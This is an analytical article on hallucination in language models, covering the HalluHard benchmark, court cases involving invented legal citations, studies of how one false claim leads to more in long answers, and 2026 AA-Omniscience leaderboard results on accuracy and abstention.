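Fan and colleagues reused many of Magesh and colleagues' legal questions in HalluHard, their test of long conversations. They tested general-purpose chatbots and graded individual claims, so their hallucination rates can't be compared with those for the commercial tools. But they tested four fields the same way, so their results show which errors search fixes in each.

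The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each for law, research and medicine and 200 for programming. The legal questions include bar exam problems, such as whether a court should admit a witness's testimony that the defendant had planned to be 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them little-known, with 5 to 30 citations, and half with more than 1,000. It wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. After the model being tested gives its first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

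The researchers limited costs by using 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and checking five claims from every answer. Their judge, also GPT-5-mini, searches for evidence in up to five rounds and can open whole web pages and PDFs. SAFE, a widely used older checker, reads only the snippets in search results, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote. The new judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. SAFE agreed with them on 81.8% of the decisions about support. This comparison covered only about 120 claims, all about research, and the new judge differed from the annotators on roughly one support decision in eight, so the rates below are approximate.

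In the table, the figures for law, research and medicine are shares of claims. The figure for code is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination, so the average combines two different measures.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
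| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Code | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The prompt told every model to cite its sources, and without search a model has to supply those citations from memory. A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so Claude's 86% rate without search doesn't mean that 86% of its medical statements were false.

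Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. In law, it helped Claude moderately but didn't help GPT-5.2. In code, it halved GPT-5.2's rate, while Claude's rose by about three points, a change small enough to be chance. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists these two models with web search as the strongest configurations, both with rates of about 30%. That matches the paper's average for Claude, but the paper reports 38.2% for GPT-5.2.

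For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report faulty references separately from claims that the source didn't support. With search, Claude's faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported claims from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These categories overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper also has no support. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is faulty or its source doesn't support it. Subtracting the share of claims with faulty references from the total share of hallucinated claims therefore gives the share that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

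| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search therefore removed most of GPT-5.2's faulty references, but the share of claims citing a real source that doesn't support them barely changed. These errors are harder for readers to catch because they have to read the source, while a quick search is enough to show that a paper doesn't exist.

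Claude reduced such errors by half. Fan and colleagues noticed that it cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources it could open. That is sensible for a model that can't read PDFs, but an encyclopedia article may not help a researcher much if they need the original result.

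### More reasoning helped one model and not another

Fan and colleagues also varied how long the models reasoned before answering the legal questions, with search turned off.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

A little reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but further effort had no consistent effect. Claude's rate hardly changed, although it cited 1,073 different references at high effort and 734 at low. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average rate of 76.8% across the four fields, slightly worse than the 75.8% of its non-reasoning counterpart.

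The researchers suggest that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. More claims would mean more errors per answer, but the share of claims that are wrong would rise only if the extra claims were more likely to be wrong than the rest, for instance because they were more specific. That is plausible, though the experiment did not measure it.

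In the medical study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, step-by-step prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. But on HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated no less often with reasoning (74.0%) than without it (72.7%). The tasks probably account for much of this difference, because reasoning can correct a mistaken inference but can't supply the wording of a guideline that the model never stored.

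### Packages and functions that don't exist

Packages are collections of code that other people have written, and programmers use them by calling their functions. Fan and colleagues look for three kinds of hallucination in code. A model may generate instructions to install a package or version that doesn't exist, such as "pandas-pro". It may import something that a real package doesn't contain, such as "dataframe" from NumPy. Or it may give a real function an argument that it doesn't accept or call a function that doesn't exist, such as "read_jsonl" from pandas, a popular Python package for working with data.

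The last of these is easy to understand because the package does have functions called "read_json" and "read_csv", and "read_jsonl" follows the same naming pattern. Porwal and colleagues' model made the reverse mistake when it inferred what a function did from its name. Software has strong naming conventions, and a model that has learned them can produce a name that fits them even when no such function exists.

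In HalluHard, function errors were more common than errors in imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because function names appear all over the web, whereas details of how a function behaves usually appear only in full source texts. That would explain invented arguments better than invented function names. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's rate from 50.3% to 41.2% of answers. It improved results in Scala, R and Elixir but not in Python.

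These rates don't estimate how often coding assistants fail in ordinary work. Some of the questions encourage invention, such as one that asks for five Scala libraries that use a particular method to keep a cluster of computers synchronized. If a model can name only three real ones, it has to give an incomplete answer or make up two. The judge also grades the code as written, while a programmer, or an assistant that can run its own code, will usually get an error message when the program reaches the invented name. An invented package name is dangerous if someone has since registered it, because the installation command then works and installs whatever that person uploaded.

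### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Its best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to a legal research service and used ChatGPT, which gave them at least six decisions that did not exist. They cited these without verifying them. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake decisions instead of correcting the record.

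Charlotin had identified 1,455 cases by May 17, 2026. In June, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total at 1,600 from 35 countries, including 1,116 in the United States, 173 in Canada and 74 in Australia. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal technology company Vaquill, lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October 10. On October 12, Vaquill found 1,492 American entries in the database, and a lawyer was the party in only 587 of them. Many of the others presumably concern people who represented themselves.

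These counts can't show whether AI tools are becoming less reliable. That would take a rate, and nobody records how many filings people write with AI. If lawyers and litigants used AI for ten times as many filings and the share with invented cases fell by half, the count would still rise fivefold. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully, or when more readers send cases to the database. For scale, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many filings people wrote with AI.

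Testing models directly gives better evidence of their reliability. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that legal hallucination rates have not consistently fallen from one GPT model to the next.

The database also gives a skewed picture of the kinds of error people meet. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. On HalluHard's research questions, models with search invented sources much less often than they cited real ones for claims those sources did not support. Some of the difference must come from litigants who used a chatbot without search, but some probably comes from how easily each error is detected. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read the opinion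 to find that a real case doesn't support the argument. Courts are therefore likely to catch fabricated cases, which search already prevents, and to miss more of the unsupported citations that remain.

Social Science Space lists the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research services, among the tools involved in the incidents, along with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. In most of the incidents, nobody had identified the tool. The list also includes Grammarly, a writing assistant, so a person who only wanted proofreading may have ended up with altered citations.

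### What the fields share and where they differ

In all four fields, models were better at names than at details. Fan and colleagues found that in law, research and medicine, every model produced more unsupported content than faulty references. In code, they found more invented function calls than packages. Their explanation is that titles and names are repeated in many places, while details appear only in the full text. This fits the statistical account of pretraining, since a detail found in only one court opinion or software manual is close to a singleton.

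Results from larger models support this reading. In law, the hallucination rate fell from 77.3% with GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, to 52.8% with the full GPT-5. In code it fell from 71.0% to 50.3%, but in research only from 96.9% to 91.1%, and in medicine from 95.3% to 92.8%. A larger model seems to help most with material that many texts discuss, such as the rules tested in bar exams or common programming functions, and much less with questions about what one paper or guideline contains.

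Models also tend to fill gaps whatever the subject. The models that supplied a price or an author missing from a web page were filling a gap, as a legal chatbot does when it invents a case to support an argument. In Fan and colleagues' tests with short questions on art, geography, history, research and science, the results did not clearly depend on the subject.

Other causes are specific to one field. In law, a source can lose its authority while its text stays the same. Legal arguments also need citations, so a request for an argument pushes the model to produce them. In programming, names follow such regular patterns that an invented function can look right. In research, PDFs cause errors because of limits in the software around the model, and this is the easiest of these problems to fix. In medicine, if the physicians' audit is right, many errors come from putting correct facts together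 in the wrong causal or temporal order, which more documents or better citations would not prevent.

The fields also differ in how mistakes get caught. A program stops when it reaches a function that doesn't exist, and an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up a suspicious case. A patient who reads a wrong dose usually has no such check. Kim, Jeong and colleagues stress that users often have far less medical expertise than the model appears to have, which makes its errors easy to miss. In their survey of 70 clinicians, about 92% had come across medical hallucinations, and about 85% thought they could harm patients.

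## How one false statement leads to more in long answers

When a language model writes a long answer, such as a legal memo or a medical summary, its input for each claim includes all the earlier ones. Suppose a model is writing about a little-known chemist and has just written "She studied at". It might give Leeds a probability of 30%, Manchester 25%, and many other universities a little each. It picks one at random according to these probabilities, say Leeds, and adds it to the text, which contains no sign that Leeds was a guess. When the model later names her supervisor, it gives chemists from Leeds a much higher probability than it would have if the text didn't mention Leeds, because students and supervisors in its training data usually belonged to the same university. If she studied in Manchester, the supervisor will probably be wrong too.

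Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before showing any working. Only 40% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of GPT-4's were right. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

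Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when they were presented in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In most cases, the models seem to have made the claim to support an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge. The percentages may be too high, because every claim tested was false, so a model biased toward answering no would also have scored well.

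These models date from 2023, but *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models, which can misstate a fact in the middle of a chain of reasoning even though they can state it correctly on its own.

### How errors add up

If an answer contains 50 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The table compares this case with two ways an error could raise the risk of later ones.

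| Effect of an error | Chance of at least one error | Average errors per answer | Average errors in answers that have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The next claim has a 50% chance of being false | 64% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| The risk for every later claim rises by 2 percentage points | 64% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Snowballing adds errors only to answers that already contain one. It can't change the number of error-free answers, so it can't change the 64%.

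In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that this kind of compounding means models that write one token at a time are "doomed". But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to argue that small improvements in accuracy can make much longer answers possible. By their formula, a model with a 2% error rate has an even chance of writing about 34 claims without a mistake, and a model with a 1% error rate has the same chance of writing about 69. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows.

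### Separating cause from difficulty

Errors could also cluster simply because a model with little knowledge of a subject will make many mistakes about it, whether or not one leads to another. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models for five facts about a topic in a single reply. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth, and from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. Almost all the models did better when the researchers asked the same questions one at a time, so combining them did some harm. But three errors in a row are also a sign that the topic is hard for the model.

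A better test changes the earlier text but keeps the task the same. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, did this by having a model replace each letter in a DNA string with its partner (A with T, C with G). An earlier mistake could not change the right answer at a later position. The researchers then altered letters the model had already written and had it rewrite a later one. Adding errors made the later letter more likely to be wrong, and correcting errors made it less likely to be wrong, but by a smaller amount.

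Errors across all the earlier output had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also did harm apart from the effect of errors, but 95% of that harm had appeared by about the 67th letter.

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a different task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the record of a model's earlier answers, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record was clean, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model continues whatever pattern it finds in its input, including a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning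 did not refer back to those answers.

Together these experiments are good evidence that errors can cause more errors, but neither required the models to recall facts. The effect could be larger in prose, because if a model names the wrong university for someone, the supervisor who would fit the text also changes.

### Larger models start better and decline faster

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in factual prose. The main evidence comes from six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off and no search. A Claude model with web search split the responses into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to show how the unsupported share changed over the course of a response. The "initial gap" is the share at the start, and "degradation" is its relative rise by the end:

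degradation = (share at the end − share at the start) / share at the start.

The table gives the results for LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions on 401 topics. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported, whole response | Unsupported at the start | Degradation | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 48% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
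| 4B | 41% | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 35% | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 31% | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 25% | 11% | 153% | 28% |

(The whole-response figures are averages and the others come from fitted curves, so they don't match exactly.)

On this test, total error falls with every increase in size, though the paper's title obscures this. The largest model is more reliable at the end of a response than the 1.7B model is at the start. On the paper's two other tests, the unsupported share fell from 91% to 35% for biographies and from 84% to 63% for subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. The 32B model did somewhat worse than the 14B on both. In the Llama and OLMo families, larger models made fewer errors overall on all three tests.

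The degradation measure also exaggerates the contrast between small and large models. The paper reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size, from 6% for the 1.7B model on biographies to 230% for the 32B model. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported at the start, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11%.

Odds don't have this ceiling, so they allow a fairer comparison between models. On LongFact++, the odds that a claim was unsupported rose 1.5-fold over the course of a response in the smallest model, 2.7-fold in the 4B model and 3.1-fold in the 32B model. Accuracy does seem to decline faster in larger models, but most of the difference with size occurs among the very small ones.

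Chakrabarti also calculated a relative risk, which is the chance that a claim is unsupported if the previous one was unsupported, divided by the chance if the previous one was supported. The table shows results from the main run, which covers models with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
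| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

These figures cover only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics where the model got everything wrong. Across all responses the ratio runs from 1.28 to 2.85, so the difficulty of the topic explains part of the clustering, and it may explain some of what remains. In models of 1.7B parameters and above, an unsupported claim raises the risk that the next one is unsupported by about 20 percentage points, whatever the model's size. The ratio keeps rising with size because the risk after a supported claim falls. At the 8B model's rates, an answer with 50 claims would contain about 18 unsupported ones, compared with 14.5 if errors had no effect on the next claim.

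To test for a cause, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A larger model from the same family, called the oracle, ran alongside the smaller one. For each candidate token *x*, the disagreement between them is

*δ*(*x*) = log *p*(model) − log *p*(oracle).

The average of *δ*, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how far that model departs from the oracle overall. The variance of *δ*, which Chakrabarti calls decoding risk, measures how unevenly that disagreement is spread over the candidates. Wherever the oracle strongly favored a token that the smaller model underrated, the procedure adjusted the next few probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average. In the best settings, this cut the variance by half.

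This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response. Their share fell from 22% to 9% in Qwen3 14B and from 61% to 39% in OLMo 3 7B. Attempts to increase the variance did not produce a similar improvement in the Qwen and OLMo models.

The result is an upper limit on what such a method could achieve. It comes from six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with about 20 to 86 runs each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs a larger model, which a developer could use instead. It intervenes many times in each response, so the result shows that the choice of words matters but not how much of the damage came from the first false claim.

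### From one turn to the next

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its input when the user asks another question. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose over three turns in law, research and medicine, where the prompts require citations, but fell in programming. Coding conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

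Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes. In the research conversations, they measured the share of wrong references from the first turn that appeared again later. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

This is weak evidence that one error leads to another. Most of the wrong references never reappeared, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cautions that repetition alone cannot establish that a later error depends on an earlier one. A model that invents a plausible paper once may invent it again for the same reason. The questions also changed. In the legal conversations, the model playing the user had instructions to ask something specific, and specific legal details are harder to recall than general rules. Narrower questions may therefore make errors more likely in law and less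 likely in programming.

*MedBench v5* (2026) tracked unsupported claims through clinical dialogues. When the researchers omitted, delayed or contradicted information, the three models they monitored made new unsupported claims about as often as they otherwise did, but more often kept earlier ones and used them in later diagnostic reasoning. Explicitly contradicting a model sometimes made it more cautious, but did not reliably stop it from keeping and using those claims.

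### Checking partway through

A model could keep one false statement from leading to more by correcting itself as it writes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of that gap, so the models could correct these errors but rarely did. Tsui attributes this to fine-tuning examples, which almost never show a writer noticing a mistake. The written-out reasoning used to train reasoning models contains many such corrections, and those models had little or no gap.

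The planted errors were mostly in arithmetic and logic, where a model can work out the right answer. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves, some of them factual, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4–11% of these errors.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide to which claims it should check. Amit and colleagues found that within a single response, many models' confidence scores separated right items from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.7. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the confidence scores less useful for finding the remaining errors.

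Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, which flags a claim when repeated samples disagree about it. Scores were about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, although the later ones were nearly four times as common. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives a likely reason self-checks fail. The model uses the same internal representations to write and to check, so a wrong belief affects both.

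Keeping the check separate from the draft helps prevent one false statement from leading to more. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers only partly solved this problem, while removing the earlier answers from the input reduced it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answers its checking questions separately so that the draft's wording influences those answers less.

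Another method, RARR, looks for outside evidence and revises the claims that lack it. A model can also select supporting passages before it writes each sentence. This makes the result easier to verify, but the model may leave out a true fact if it misses the passage that contains it.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested when to check for hallucinations in a chain of AI agents that each reworked the previous one's output. The share of hallucinations that survived was 42 percentage points lower with checks between stages than with the same tools used once at the end. Over four stages, a false statement that was easy to look up became part of an approved conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 points. Late checks are probably harder in a single long answer too. A search can easily correct "Leeds" right after the model writes it, but by the end of the biography the supervisor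 and the thesis may need correcting as well.

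## How much hallucination remains in the models of 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, or commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. AA-Omniscience has measured closed-book errors in the leading models for just over a year. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models, answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly. The most accurate model on the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but most models score slightly lower on the new version.

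### What the test measures

An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. It then rewrote or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular page. For example, nobody could answer "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" without seeing the example, so the agent changed it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.

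Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Most people ask chatbots easier questions than these, so models are probably wrong more often on the test than in everyday use.

The prompt in the original test, however, probably made the models guess less often than they would if a user simply asked them equally hard questions. It told each model that abstaining was better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it was confident. Few users add such instructions. Similar ones sharply reduced how often models made things up when they had to fill in items missing from web pages.

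### Results on the original questions

The table shows selected results on the first version of the test. The share wrong is accuracy minus net score, or is calculated from the hallucination rate where no net score was available. The net scores for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5, and the hallucination rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, were also calculated from the other columns. The published figures are rounded, so the calculated ones may be off by a point or two, or by about four points for those two hallucination rates.

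| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Share wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |
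| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | 20% | 51% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score among 36 models, but nearly half of its answers were wrong. Leaving out partly correct answers, it gave 67 answers per 100 questions, and 31 of those were wrong. By September 2026, three developers had models with net scores of 42 or 43, though the models reached those scores in different ways.

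In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50 of every 100 questions right and about 8 wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63 right and about 20 wrong. Astra gave about 25 more answers, roughly half of which were right. With a penalty of one point per error, the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancel out. Argon is the better choice if the penalty is much larger than that, and Astra is better if it is smaller.

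### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can reduce its share of wrong answers by knowing more, which leaves fewer questions to guess on, or by guessing on fewer of the questions it can't answer. The share wrong is the product of the two:

share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

OpenAI's models show both kinds of improvement, one after the other. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, so the newer model was no more likely to decline to answer when it didn't know. The share of questions answered wrongly still fell from 49% to 37%, because accuracy rose by 18 points.

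GPT-6 Astra then reduced the share of questions answered wrongly to 20%. Its accuracy was six points higher than GPT-5.5's. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5, it would have answered 32% of the questions wrongly (86% of the 37% it didn't get right). By this estimate, about 5 points of the improvement came from extra knowledge and about 12 from less guessing.

Google's improvement came entirely from less guessing. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon gave five fewer correct answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. xAI had made a similar change earlier in the year. Its Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% in November 2025. In April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 17%, the lowest of any model at the time, on the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues.

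These results bear on Yona and colleagues' utility tax, the correct answers a model gives up to avoid errors. Argon gave almost two thirds fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, while its accuracy was only 9% lower in relative terms. The comparison suggests a small tax but may understate it, because Argon is newer and may have stored many more facts, in which case it gave up more correct answers than the drop in accuracy shows.

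### Harder questions and a new grader

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions, along with saturated questions, which no longer separate the leading models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. The grader, the model that marks each answer, changed from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

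The average net score fell by 2 points and the median by 0.6, so the change probably affected a few models much more than the rest. Removing saturated questions also makes the test a weaker measure of absolute reliability. If the makers keep dropping questions that the best models have learned to answer, error rates on the test can stay the same while error rates on a fixed set of questions fall.

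Comparisons within the new version avoid these problems. At its launch, the highest net score was 48, for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was also tested, so it scored no higher than that. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came out two weeks later, and Artificial Analysis now lists it at 67, at least 19 points above Fable 5.1 on the same questions.

With 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and abstains or answers partly correctly on the other 9%. That implies a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%, though rounding means the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. About one in eight of its full answers is wrong. Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer, so it makes few errors mainly because it seldom lacks one.

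Some of those answers may come from another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. The leaderboard labels the tested version "Default Fallback", which presumably means a different Claude model answers when a safeguard blocks a question.

Reasoning for longer makes little difference on this test, at least at the upper settings. Fable 5.2's accuracy is 77% at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum, and it gets 12–13% of questions wrong at all three. GPT-6 Astra's net score on the September leaderboard was 44 at high effort and 43 at the setting above. Effort matters far more on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes coding, science and office work. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 there at low effort and 58 at the maximum.

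Missing knowledge remains a problem for the best models on other tests too. On HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question selection from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. These scores don't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions.

### Gemini 4 and the 4% rate

On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both have a hallucination rate of 4%. Even without knowing Argon's accuracy on the new questions, we can conclude that it answers at most 4% of them wrong. If it still gets half of them right, as it did in September, it gets about 2% wrong. Out of 3,000 questions, that would be about 60 wrong answers, compared with about 360 for Fable 5.2.

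Argon must also answer far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't give the answers it has. When the new version launched, no model tested, including Argon, had a net score above 48. If Argon's current hallucination rate comes from that run, its accuracy can't be much above 50%, which is nearly 30 points below Fable's.

| Per 100 questions, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
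|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if its accuracy is 50% | 50 | 2 | 48 |

On these figures, Fable is more useful than Argon unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good (79 − 12*L* equals 50 − 2*L* when *L* is 2.9). A wrong answer about a drug dose or legal deadline could plausibly do that much harm, and Argon would then be the better choice.

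It is unclear why Argon's rate fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones. Google may have changed the model after September, when only selected users had access to it, and the new grader may classify borderline answers differently. Corrections to the questions could also matter more for a cautious model, because faulty questions can account for much of the error in a model that makes few mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the original questions had a faulty reference answer, and that the grader marked every answer to them as wrong. Argon answered about 58% of all questions, so these faults would account for about 3 of its 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94%, so they would account for only about 5 of its 37.

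A very low hallucination rate is not impressive on its own. On the September leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model of that size can store few expert facts, so it probably abstained on nearly everything. On the current leaderboard, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%. Argon's result is notable because the model also answered half of the original questions correctly.

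Both achievements matter when a model can search the web. Recognizing that it lacks an answer can prompt a model to look it up, which is why Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may suit work with search tools. But a model also needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from their launch announcement, a user asks about MCP (Model Context Protocol), and a model unfamiliar with the term searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

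### Whether larger models guess more

Larger models generally store more facts, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with the number of parameters among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. The most accurate model at launch, Grok 4, also had 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, the head of xAI. The hallucination rate follows no such pattern. Here are six models tested on the original questions, with the sizes of the first three taken from their names:

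| Model | Total parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | 1% |
| G9v3-3B | 3 billion | 12% |
| G9v3-39A5B | 39 billion | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |

The table is weak evidence that guessing increases with size, because the three small models had the lowest rates on the whole leaderboard and so are not typical of small models. The two G9v3 models are a better comparison because they appear to belong to one family. One is 13 times the size of the other, but their rates are almost the same. Among the three largest models, GLM-5.2 is nearly twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B but guesses much less.

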